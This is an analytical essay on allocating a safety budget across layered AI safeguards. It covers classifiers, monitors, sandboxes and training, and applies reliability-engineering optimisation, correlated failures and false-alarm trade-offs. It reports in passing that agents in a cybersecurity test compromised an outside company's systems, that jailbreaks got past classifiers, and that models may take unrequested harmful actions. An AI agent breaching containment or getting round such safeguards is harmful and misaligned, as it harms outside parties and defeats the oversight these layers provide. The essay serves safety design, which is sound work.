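# Allocating a Limited Safety Budget Across Correlated AI Safeguards

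## Why layered AI safeguards need a budget decision

AI developers use several safeguards, or layers, at once to prevent harm from their systems. For example, a company that sells access to a large language model will usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate software that screens inputs and outputs, and restrict the files, networks and tools the model can use. No safeguard works every time and each one costs money, so someone has to decide how much to spend on each.

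Safeguards come in three kinds. Alignment measures change what the model tends to do, mainly through training. In refusal training, for example, the developer rewards the model for declining requests such as help breaking into a bank's network. Constraint measures check individual inputs, outputs or actions without changing the model's tendencies. A typical one is a classifier, often a smaller model, that reads each draft answer and blocks those that look like weapon-making instructions. Containment measures limit what the system can reach or damage. For example, a sandbox is a sealed computing environment where a coding agent can run programs without affecting anything outside.

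In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI sorts its own protections in nearly the same way, into monitoring, alignment, and security measures that limit what its systems can access or affect. Monitoring counts as a constraint measure if a person or program acts on the alarm, because a monitor that only keeps a log prevents nothing by itself.

The kinds of safeguards matter because AI can cause harm in different ways. *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of how OpenAI prepared its Astra model for release, distinguishes malicious people using the model from the model taking unauthorised actions without a malicious user. A sandbox may well stop an agent from attacking an outside server, but it won't block a written answer that helps a user build a weapon, because the answer is supposed to leave the sandbox. A developer with ten safeguards may therefore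 have only three or four that protect against any particular danger.

### Defence in depth and the multiplication argument

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The idea is much older than AI. Nuclear engineers, for example, try to make a plant's normal operation highly reliable, but also install surveillance and prepare emergency responses in case it fails. The usual illustration is James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents. Each safeguard is a slice, each hole is a condition in which that safeguard fails, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up.

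Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast this with the "unitary model" of AI safety, the hope of finding one extremely dependable technique. They doubt that such a technique exists, because protection against catastrophic risks must be very unlikely to fail, and every technique depends on fallible things such as the people who write the safety code and the hardware that runs it. Combining several mediocre protections looks like a more realistic way to achieve that low a chance of failure.

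How small is a matter of arithmetic. Call the chance that a safeguard fails to stop a harmful case put to it its miss probability, and the chance that every safeguard in a set misses the same harmful case the joint miss probability. If the safeguards fail independently of one another, the joint figure is the product of the separate ones:

joint miss probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails one time in a hundred with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, they all fail together one time in ten, and the other nine add no protection beyond the first.

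The stack of ten is either a hundred million times safer than the one good safeguard or ten times more dangerous, depending only on how much the layers' failures overlap. The individual layers are the same in both cases, so a developer could test all ten separately, get the same score for each, and still not know which case applied.

Real safeguards presumably fall between these extremes. The probability that every layer misses a harmful case is always the first layer's miss probability, times the chance that the second layer misses a case the first one missed, times the chance that the third misses a case both missed, and so on. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful cases and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If the second layer instead misses half of the cases that get past the first, together they miss 5%, even though each still misses 10% on its own. Dung and Mai's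 comparison of seven alignment methods suggests that shared failure conditions are common, at least among methods that build on the standard way of training language models.

A miss probability also depends on the cases used to measure it. OpenAI tested Astra on a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts that people or programs devise to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The miss probabilities for the model layer alone were therefore 8.5% and 41%. Astra's figure is close to the one in ten of the worked example, but it was measured only on that set of jailbreaks. An attacker with a new method might succeed much more often, and one who simply asks might succeed less often.

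### What the budget consists of

Developers have to choose which safeguards to install because each layer costs money and can require other sacrifices. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe, and they think the main sacrifice is often performance. Their extreme example is a proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010, which would prevent catastrophes but which hardly anyone would accept. Developers are more tempted to skip safeguards that require larger sacrifices.

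In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave unusually concrete figures for what safeguards cost. In July, agents running one of its cybersecurity tests compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by strengthening several layers of safeguards at once.

Computing power is the easiest to measure of the resources that safeguards use. OpenAI's new monitoring system runs detectors on the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the share varies a good deal between workloads. Suppose a company has 120 units of computing power and uses 100 to run its models and 20 to monitor them. Adding a second monitor with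 the same overhead would leave only about 86 units for running the models.

Monitoring also takes staff time. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so staff must be available whenever an alarm comes in. The containment work took substantial engineering effort as well, and OpenAI describes the resulting cost and delay to its research as "great".

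For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It paused its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. For a company racing others, delay may be the most painful item on the list because money cannot recover the lost time.

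The remaining burden falls on users, through false alarms, which are harmless cases that a safeguard blocks. OpenAI warned customers that Astra's protections would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might have to review the action before continuing, while a task in software that calls the model directly would stop. The company expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Some of that friction affected defenders, who look for security flaws in order to fix them, because only a small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity functions at first.

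A harmful request has to get past every layer, but any single layer can block a harmless one. Ten independent layers that each stop 1% of legitimate work will together stop 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6% of it. Adding such layers therefore pushes the joint miss probability towards zero but raises the false alarm rate. If users will tolerate only a limited rate of false alarms, the developer has to divide that allowance among the layers.

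Some safeguards take resources to develop but barely affect users. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that training its Gemini models to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material they read made attacks succeed less often, with no significant effect on normal tasks. The training still required computing power and researchers' time.

Within a fixed budget, whatever one layer uses is unavailable to the others. OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face incident is probably the clearest example. The company had concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest workloads, and had not extended it to every run in which a model used tools. This was an allocation decision. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards already running on its public products would have prevented the incident, which suggests that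 it had an effective protection but was not using it where it was needed.

Containment can also delay alignment work. After the incident, many research workloads, including safety and alignment research, had to move into more strictly isolated environments before they could run again. OpenAI prioritized moving the safety and alignment work, which shortened the delay but did not eliminate it.

A company can enlarge its whole safety budget. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was pausing frontier training and shifting resources towards safety. The newsletter thezvi quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that a lot of computing power had gone to the new monitoring systems as well as to alignment research. The safety layers gained resources from model training rather than from each other. A bigger budget loosens the trade-off, but OpenAI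 still had to decide how to divide the new computing power between monitoring and alignment research.

### How the labs describe layering

The leading companies all endorse defence in depth. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." It cited aerospace and nuclear power as models and explained that all the defences would have to fail for an incident to occur. Its newer statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), applies the idea to each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model internally, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. By then, the Hugging Face incident had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens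 model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) arranges its mitigations similarly, from model training through safeguards during use to monitoring and account enforcement after launch. It also has headings for "AI control" and trusted access. Of the three kinds, trusted access is probably closest to containment, though the fit is slightly awkward because it limits who can use the model's abilities rather than what the model can reach.

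Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planned its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as four main layers, beginning with access controls. It designed each layer to catch misuse that might have passed the earlier ones. Layers must do this to add any protection, but designing them to do it does not guarantee that they will. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the protections now in force, which include classifiers, access controls that exempt trusted users from those classifiers, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the protections), bug bounties, threat intelligence and security controls. Anthropic expects these protections to meet its own standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

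The companies list their layers, and OpenAI gives a rough estimate of the resources one of them uses. None of these descriptions includes a formal method for dividing money, staff or computing power among the layers. A company may well have such a method internally, or it may rely on the judgement of experienced people.

The companies' published policies set something like a minimum standard for safety. According to *All the labs AI safety plans*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI take the same broad approach of testing models for dangerous capabilities and, if they find any, adding safeguards to reduce the risk. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, OpenAI will not release a model above its "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Anthropic's policy is that developers should make a strong argument that their systems are safe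 enough.

A pass mark is useful, and arguably what the public should care about most. It shows a developer when to stop adding safeguards, but not where to spend the next dollar or assign the next engineer. Two quite different mixes of training, classifiers and sandboxing might both pass, with one costing twice as much as the other. If neither passed, the developer would have to work out which layer to strengthen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to November of that year, judged that even the strongest companies lacked credible long-term strategies for managing risk.

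Developers still need to know which set of safeguards leaves the least risk for a given budget or, if they have a fixed pass mark, which set reaches it at the lowest cost. If layers failed independently, their prices and separate miss probabilities would be enough to work out the joint miss probability of any affordable set. When failures overlap, this information is not enough, and the best purchase may be a safeguard with mediocre results in its own tests. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that research funding should often go to techniques that fail in different circumstances from the rest, even where a more reliable technique is available.

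## The redundancy allocation problem and how it maps onto AI safeguards

Engineers face much the same choice when they build something that must not fail. Spare parts make a system more reliable, but they cost money and take up room. The redundancy allocation problem is to choose which parts to back up, and the type and number of spares for each, so that the system is as reliable as possible within those limits. Coit and Zio, in *The Evolution of System Reliability Optimization*, describe it as the most widely studied problem in their field. Money may not be the tightest limit. Ushakov, in *Optimal Resources Allocation*, gives the example of a submarine, where the volume or weight of the spares matters most.

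### Series and parallel arrangements

Components are in series when the system needs all of them to work, and in parallel when any one of them is enough. A torch needs both its battery and its bulb, so these are in series. A hospital's two emergency generators are in parallel if either can carry the full load. If two components each work 90% of the time and fail independently, the pair works 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time in series and 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% of the time in parallel. Many real designs are series-parallel, meaning that the system needs several subsystems and each subsystem contains interchangeable components.

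"Series" and "parallel" describe what the system needs to work, which can differ from the physical layout. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a textbook on industrial shutdown equipment, describes two controllers with their output circuits connected in series so that either can shut the plant down. The plant is in danger only if both controllers fail to act, so for catching dangers they are in parallel. Similarly, a request to an AI system may pass through an input classifier, then the model, then an output classifier, but the three are in parallel if any one can stop the harm.

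### The problem written out

To apply this to AI, treat each threat as a subsystem and each safeguard against it as a component. The threats are in series because the developer has to stop all of them. The safeguards against any one threat are in parallel because one success is enough. If all the safeguards fail independently, the problem is to maximise

R = ∏ᵢ (1 − ∏ⱼ pᵢⱼ^xᵢⱼ)

subject to

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ C

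Here i indexes the threats and j the kinds of safeguard available against each. A safeguard of kind j against threat i has miss probability pᵢⱼ and costs cᵢⱼ. The developer has a budget C and chooses xᵢⱼ, the number of such safeguards to install. The inner product is the joint miss probability for one threat, so R is the chance of stopping one harmful case from every threat. *A BAT-based Exact-Solution Algorithm for the Series-Parallel Redundancy Allocation Problem* (Yeh, 2022) gives the same formula for machine parts, using reliabilities instead of miss probabilities and adding a limit on weight. A developer who had to reach a fixed R would instead minimise the cost of reaching it.

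The formula requires a developer to group safeguards by threat, but people usually list them differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), for example, groups them by stage, such as model training and product deployment.

### An example with two threats

Suppose a developer worries about misuse and about loss of control, where the model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. Each layer against misuse costs 2 units and misses 20% of harmful cases. Each layer against loss of control costs 3 units and misses 30%. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that all the layers fail independently.

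With a budget of 10 units, the best plan is two layers against each threat. The joint miss probabilities are 0.2² = 4% for misuse and 0.3² = 9% for loss of control, so the system is safe with probability 0.96 × 0.91, or 87.4%. With 12 units, the developer can add a third misuse layer and reach 90.3%. With 13, it is better to replace that layer with a third loss-of-control layer, which gives 93.4%.

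| Budget | Misuse layers | Loss-of-control layers | Chance of stopping both threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 56.0% |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 67.2% |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 72.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 87.4% |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 90.3% |
| 13 | 2 | 3 | 93.4% |
| 15 | 3 | 3 | 96.5% |

The value of another layer depends on how much harm the existing layers let through. A third misuse layer lowers the joint miss probability for misuse by 3.2 percentage points, from 4% to 0.8%, while a third loss-of-control layer lowers the joint miss probability for loss of control by 6.3 points, from 9% to 2.7%. Anyone comparing the products one at a time would still prefer the misuse layers, because they are cheaper and miss less.

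The best plan for a larger budget also may not include everything in the best plan for a smaller one. A developer who spends 12 units on the best plan and later receives one more stays at 90.3%, because the best plan for 13 units has one fewer misuse layer. A developer who expects more money soon may do better to wait than to buy the third misuse layer now.

### How engineers solve it

With two threats, a planner can list all the affordable plans and pick the best. For larger systems, the classic exact method is dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. Reliability was among its first applications.

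The method takes the threats one at a time. The developer first finds the best protection against misuse that each possible sum can buy. Then, for each total budget, the developer tries every split between misuse and loss of control and keeps only the best. With 12 units, for instance, the developer can spend 3, 6 or 9 on loss of control and the rest on misuse. These splits give 69.9%, 90.3% and 77.8%, so the developer keeps the 90.3% plan. To add a third threat, the developer would combine it with the saved plans, without revisiting the discarded ones.

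For large systems, dynamic programming needs far fewer comparisons than checking every design. Fyffe, Hines and Lee devised a test problem that became standard, with 14 subsystems, three or four kinds of component for each, and limits on both cost and weight. Nakagawa and Miyazaki later produced 33 versions of it with different weight limits. Yeh counts about 7.6 × 10³³ possible designs if each subsystem can hold up to eight components. But there are only 4,276 ways to fill the individual subsystems, added up across all 14, so dynamic programming under the cost limit of 130 needs at most about 560,000 comparisons.

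Each additional limit multiplies the number of comparisons. Tracking weight as well as cost would raise it to around 100 million. A modern computer can handle that easily, but Fyffe, Hines and Lee avoided the larger table by turning the weight limit into a penalty in the objective. An AI developer with separate limits on money, staff time, computing power, delay and false alarms would need an even larger table.

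Chern proved in *On the computational complexity of reliability redundancy allocation in a series system* (1992) that some versions of the problem are NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Some cases can still be solved quickly. Ghare and Taylor, in *Optimal Redundancy for Reliability in Series Systems*, used branch and bound, which discards a group of designs once a calculation shows that none of them can beat the best one found so far. According to Coit and Zio, Ghare and Taylor solved problems with as many as 99 subsystems and 10 constraints. Yeh's exact algorithm solves the Fyffe benchmark within 8 seconds when given a starting estimate of the achievable reliability, and within 60 seconds without one.

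Engineers also use heuristics, which usually find good designs but cannot guarantee the best one. Hsieh, Chen and Bricker (1997) used genetic algorithms, which start with a population of random designs, combine and alter the better ones, and repeat. *Large-scale benchmarking of multi-objective soft-computing metaheuristics for redundancy allocation* (2025) compared methods of this kind on six systems with between 5 and 15 subsystems.

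The size of the problem will probably not trouble AI developers much. Twenty candidate safeguards, each either installed or left out, make about a million possible sets, and a laptop can check them all. Finding believable miss probabilities to put into the formula is harder, but some versions of the problem allow for uncertain probabilities.

### The greedy rule

A simpler method is to buy one layer at a time, always choosing the one that adds most per unit of cost. Ushakov measures the addition by the logarithm of reliability. Logarithms turn the product over threats into a sum, so a developer can work out what a layer adds against one threat without knowing how well the others are covered. If Rᵢ(x) is the chance of stopping threat i with x layers, the score for the next layer is

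(ln Rᵢ(x + 1) − ln Rᵢ(x)) / cᵢ

In the example, the developer starts with one layer against each threat, at a total cost of 5. A second misuse layer scores ln(0.96/0.80)/2 = 0.091, and a second loss-of-control layer scores ln(0.91/0.70)/3 = 0.087. The developer buys the misuse layer first and then the loss-of-control layer, which brings the total cost to 10 and gives the best plan for that budget. A third misuse layer scores 0.016 and a third loss-of-control layer scores 0.022, so under the rule the developer buys the loss-of-control layer next, which gives the best plan for a budget of 13.

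The rule can go wrong when the remaining budget is too small for the next purchase. With 12 units, the developer has 2 left after buying two layers of each kind and cannot afford the loss-of-control layer that comes next under the rule. The obvious fix is to skip it and buy the best layer that is still affordable, which gives the correct answer here. Ushakov works through a larger case with a budget of 40 units, where the rule stops at 36 because the next part costs 8. Spending the last 4 units on cheap parts cuts the system's chance of failure from 0.33% to 0.16%.

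Skipping does not always help. With 8 units, a developer who follows the rule buys the second misuse layer, cannot use the remaining unit, and ends with 67.2%. Buying the second loss-of-control layer instead would have given 72.8%.

The mathematician Frank Proschan proved that, when each further component adds less than the one before, every plan the greedy rule produces along the way is efficient, meaning no cheaper plan does as well. But the rule misses some efficient plans, such as those for 8 and 12 units. A developer with a rough budget could reasonably use the rule and round the budget to the cost of the nearest plan it produces. If the budget is a hard limit, it makes sense to check other plans too.

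### Adding layers or improving them

So far the developer has bought safeguards of fixed quality. In what Coit and Zio call the reliability allocation problem, the designer keeps the structure fixed and pays to make the existing components more reliable. In the reliability-redundancy allocation problem, the designer chooses both how many components to use and how reliable to make them.

AI developers face the combined version of the problem, since they can buy a second classifier or spend the same money on better training data for the one they have. If layers miss independently, adding a layer with miss probability p multiplies the threat's joint miss probability by p, while improving an existing layer from p to q multiplies it by q/p. At equal cost, improvement is better only if q is less than p². A classifier that misses 30% of harmful cases would have to miss fewer than 9% for improvement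 to beat adding another one like it, and a classifier that misses 10% would have to miss fewer than 1%.

This is a demanding standard, which explains why redundancy appeals to engineers, but it holds only if the new layer fails independently of the old ones. If the new layer misses half of what the others miss, improving an existing layer is the better choice once it cuts that layer's miss probability by more than half.

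### Where the mapping strains

The most serious difficulty is that a copy of a classifier fails exactly as the original does. One of two identical pumps can wear out while the other keeps running, but two copies of a deterministic classifier give the same verdict on every input. According to Coit and Zio, early work in reliability commonly assumed components that share the same failure behaviour but fail independently. Software copies share the same failure behaviour but do not fail independently. If every extra layer in the example were an exact copy, a developer who spent 10 units would be safe 56% of the time, the same as one who spent 5.

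So for AI safeguards xᵢⱼ should usually be 0 or 1, and each additional layer has to be a different product, though even that may not be enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small open language model and scored each on the same 800 attack prompts. One was a filter for improbable text, and another read the model's early internal activity. These two work in quite different ways, but neither blocked any of the prompts, so on those inputs they were in effect the same safeguard. *SAGE* (2026) cautiously concludes that, without measured diversity, a developer may be able to claim no more protection than the strongest single layer provides. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found that a check's accuracy on its own does not predict what it adds to a stack. Versions of the redundancy allocation problem that allow for shared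 causes of failure try to account for this dependence between layers.

Repetition can help a little if the inputs vary. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards queries the same model on four slightly scrambled copies of each prompt and takes a vote. It lowered the success rate of their main attack from 74% to 65%.

A second difficulty is that one safeguard may serve several threats, whereas the standard formula assigns each component to a single subsystem. Suppose the developer in the example can buy a monitor for 5 units that misses 20% of misuse cases and 20% of loss-of-control cases. It looks too expensive as a misuse layer, because an ordinary one misses the same share for 2 units. It also looks too expensive as a loss-of-control layer. But one ordinary layer of each kind plus the monitor costs 10 units and gives (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.3 × 0.2), or 90.2%, compared with 87.4% for the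 best plan without the monitor. If a company's misuse and loss-of-control teams had separate budgets, each team might well reject it.

Ushakov describes a version of the problem for systems that perform several tasks with some shared parts. The designer minimises total cost while meeting a separate reliability requirement for each task. Ushakov says this version rarely comes up, but it is probably the normal case in AI, where the tasks are protecting against different threats. The shared parts complicate dynamic programming, because money spent on one threat also changes the protection against another.

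The formula also treats all threats as equally frequent and equally harmful, which is easier to fix. When the joint miss probabilities are small, the chance that something gets through is roughly their sum, so the developer can multiply each probability by how often the threat arises and how much harm it would do. In the example, if misuse did three times as much harm as loss of control, the best plan for 13 units would have three misuse layers and two loss-of-control layers, with one unit unspent. The best plan changes when misuse does about twice as much harm as loss of control.

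### Order and arrangement

In the standard formula, the order of the components doesn't matter. It does matter in some reliability problems, mostly those with standby parts that take over when another part fails. *A Bi-Objective Markov Decision Process Design approach to redundancy allocation* (2025) mentions the order of switching as one of the extra decisions a designer may face. For AI safeguards, order can affect cost, false alarms and whether two layers are in parallel at all.

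Anthropic's classifiers show that a layer's cost depends on the layers before it, which the formula doesn't account for. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a cheap classifier on all traffic and sends only the exchanges it flags, about 10%, to a more accurate one that costs about three times as much. If running the accurate classifier on everything costs 1 unit, the cheap one costs about 0.33 and the accurate one adds only 0.1, for a total of 0.43. Putting the accurate classifier first would save almost nothing.

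However, the two stages are not redundant in the usual sense, because the system refuses an exchange only if both classifiers flag it. A harmful exchange gets through if either one misses it. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this arrangement "confirm" and contrasts it with "screen", where the second check examines what the first one passed and either can block. For catching harm, the stages are in series under "confirm" and in parallel under "screen". Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the threshold of the first classifier, which uses less compute, so that it flags the vast majority of their known attacks. They can do this because a flag at that stage does not by itself lead to a refusal.

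*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a different arrangement that Google has tried for its Gemini models. A probe that needs little compute decides the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model that needs much more. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the language model increased the error rate, although these measurements were substantially uncertain. Neither the series formula nor the parallel one describes this system.

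### How false alarms accumulate

The standard formula covers only missed dangers, but a safeguard can also fail by raising a false alarm. If any layer can block a request, layer j blocks a share fⱼ of harmless requests, and false alarms are independent across layers, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − fⱼ). This is close to the sum of the fⱼ when the rates are small.

Safety engineers have the same problem with shutdown equipment, which can stop a plant when there is no danger. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) explains that adding a second device, so that either can trigger a shutdown, reduces the chance of missing a danger more than tenfold but doubles the rate of false shutdowns. Engineers can reduce false shutdowns by requiring several devices to agree. The table applies the idea to classifiers that each miss 20% of harmful cases and block 1% of harmless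 ones, assuming their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 20% | 1% |
| Two, either can block | 4% | 1.99% |
| Two, both must agree | 36% | 0.01% |
| Three, any can block | 0.8% | 2.97% |
| Three, two must agree | 10.4% | 0.03% |

Requiring two out of three to agree improves on a single classifier in both respects, at three times the cost.

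When components can fail in two ways, adding redundancy eventually makes the system worse. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out the best number of components for such systems, as Gen, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976) recount. Suppose that any one of the same classifiers can block a request, that one request in a thousand is harmful, and that missing a harmful request is a thousand times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Out of a million requests, a third classifier stops another 32 harmful ones, which outweighs the roughly 9,800 false alarms it adds because stopping 32 harmful requests is worth 32,000 false alarms. A fourth stops only 6.4 more, worth 6,400 false alarms, but adds about 9,700, so the developer should stop at three even if the fourth is free.

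A stack of safeguards may refuse more harmless prompts than it would if the safeguards' errors were independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. The model refused 8% of them with no safeguard, and between 8% and 39% with a single safeguard. Across the single-safeguard tests, 60% of the prompts were refused at least once, less than the 81% that independence would predict, because the safeguards often led to refusals of the same prompts. But the full stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the layers alter the prompt or the model's instructions, so later layers received different input than in the separate tests. Ordinary requests would presumably cause fewer refusals than prompts designed to look suspicious, but the interaction is still a reason not to calculate a stack's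 false alarm rate from the rates of its parts.

A limit on false alarms can be included in the optimization, like the weight limit on a submarine's spares. Each layer's "weight" is roughly its own false alarm rate, and the total must stay below what users will tolerate. Adding a second limit can change which designs are worth considering. In one of Ushakov's examples, a weight limit rules out the most reliable design within budget. The best remaining design costs more and is less reliable, so a comparison that ignored weight would have discarded it.

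In the two-threat example, suppose that each layer blocks 1% of harmless requests and users will accept at most 4% in total. Four layers block 3.9% and a fifth would raise this to 4.9%, so the developer has to stop at two layers against each threat, however large the budget. A developer with 13 units would then have 3 left over, which could still go towards improving a loss-of-control layer. That layer would have to miss 9% of cases instead of 30% to give as much protection as adding another layer would have.

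## What safeguards cost and how their returns diminish

Developers can spend a safety budget on improving individual layers as well as on adding whole ones. For example, they can label another thousand examples for a classifier, give a monitor more computing power, or have an engineer spend another week on a sandbox. Each layer's miss probability then depends on how much the developer spends on it, and the developer can divide the budget among layers in any proportion.

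### Dividing a continuous budget

Let pᵢ(xᵢ) be the miss probability of layer i after the developer spends xᵢ on it. If the layers fail independently, the aim is to minimise p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × … × pₙ(xₙ) while the spending adds up to the budget. As with the greedy rule, it is easier to work with the sum of the logarithms. At the best division, moving a little money from one layer to another cannot lower that sum, so ln pᵢ must be falling at the same rate in every layer that receives money:

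−p₁′(x₁) / p₁(x₁) = −p₂′(x₂) / p₂(x₂) = … = −pₙ′(xₙ) / pₙ(xₙ)

Here p′ is the change in miss probability per extra unit of spending, so each ratio is a proportional cut. The last unit spent on each funded layer must cut that layer's miss probability by the same proportion. If a layer gets no money, its first unit must offer no larger a proportional cut.

Proportional reductions matter because the layers' miss probabilities multiply. Cutting one layer's miss probability by a tenth cuts the joint miss probability by a tenth, whether that layer's miss probability falls from 50% to 45% or from 1% to 0.9%.

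Suppose two layers follow the curve p = (1 + x)^(−a), with a = 2 for the first and a = 1 for the second. The budget is 4 units. The proportional cut from the last unit is a/(1 + x), so the condition is 2/(1 + x₁) = 1/(1 + x₂). Together with x₁ + x₂ = 4, this gives 3 units for the first layer and 1 for the second.

| Spending on each layer | First layer misses | Second layer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
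| 3 and 1 | 6.3% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 2 and 2 | 11.1% | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 4 and 0 | 4.0% | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1.76 and 2.24 | 13.1% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The last row shows the result if the developer equalises percentage points instead of proportions. This shifts money towards the weaker layer and does slightly worse than leaving that layer out. Under the best plan, the second layer still misses half of all harmful cases, so anyone who audited it alone would probably think it had been neglected.

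When layers protect against different threats, the developer should multiply each layer's proportional cut by the expected harm still getting through from that threat, and divide the budget so that the results are equal. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) works through a similar problem for an imaginary appliance maker that protects its databases in steps of $1 million. Two of the databases would each cost $100 million if breached. The one with an 80% chance of a breach gets $3 million, and the one with a 20% chance gets $4 million. In the example, spending reduces the risk of a breach faster at the more exposed database, so after three steps a fourth would save only about $0.6 million there, compared with $1 million at the other.

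### When it pays to concentrate

That example follows a model from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which studies two families of curves. In the first, spending z lowers the chance of a breach from v to v/(αz + 1)^β, which is the curve in the table above if v and α are both 1. In the second, the chance falls exponentially to v^(αz + 1), so each further unit of spending multiplies it by the same factor.

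Returns diminish on both curves in that each unit of spending removes fewer percentage points than the one before, but the proportional cut shrinks only on the power-law curve. If p = e^(−kx), the proportional cut stays at k however much the developer has already spent, and the best plan puts everything into the layer with the largest k. With k = 1 for one layer, k = 0.8 for the other and a budget of 4, spending everything on the first gives a joint miss probability of 1.8%, while an equal split gives 2.7%. Independence alone is therefore not a reason to spread money across layers, because the best split also depends on the shape of the curves.

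Real safeguards presumably have a floor, a share of cases that they miss whatever the developer spends. Even a perfect sandbox, for instance, doesn't stop harmful answers. Gordon and Loeb allow for this in a variation where security spending cannot remove part of the risk. Suppose each exponential layer always misses at least 5% of cases, so that p = 0.05 + 0.95e^(−kx). Now spending everything on the first layer gives 6.7% and an equal split gives 4.3%. As a layer approaches its floor, further money hardly changes its miss probability, and the other layer becomes the better buy. (If the two layers share a floor because they miss the same cases, removing the shared cause may be better than either.)

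### Start-up costs

The calculations so far assume that even a small first payment buys some protection. Gordon and Loeb assume this too, reasoning that most firms already have some security in place, but they acknowledge that a firm often has to make a large investment before it sees any result.

Suppose the second layer in the power-law example costs 1 unit to set up. With a budget of 4, the best plan that uses both layers leaves a joint miss probability of 5.4%, while spending everything on the first layer leaves 4.0%, so the developer should fund only the first layer. The second layer becomes worthwhile at a budget of 5.75. The developer should then cut spending on the first layer from 5.75 to 3.5 and move the 2.25 units to the second in one step, 1 for set-up and 1.25 for improvement, a change that a developer who considered only small adjustments would never make.

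Some layers also have increasing returns at small scale. A monitor that raises alarms at all hours is of limited use until enough staff are on duty to answer them, so the third hire may add more than the first. The equal-proportion condition can then be misleading. An equal split between two identical layers always satisfies it, but that split could be the worst one available if neither layer works well on half the budget. The developer has to compare it with plans that leave out a layer.

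The more a safeguard is used, the less its start-up overhead adds to each use. *AgentBound* (2025) found that sandboxing an agent's tool servers added roughly 150 to 400 milliseconds to each server's start-up, but less than a millisecond to each operation after that. The same presumably applies to training a classifier, which costs about the same whether a company handles a thousand requests a day or a hundred million.

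### What classifiers cost

Constraint measures have the best cost data, mostly from Anthropic. In February 2025 Anthropic described its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. The company writes rules about which content is allowed, has a model generate examples from them, and trains the classifiers on those examples. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased computing power use by 23.7%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

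Cutting successful attacks by 95% for a quarter more computing power seems worthwhile, but this result was measured on a fixed set of attacks. In a public challenge that month, 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. One of them found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the older design with three newer ones. The table shows how much computing each design uses relative to the older one. A serious vulnerability is any attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

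| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
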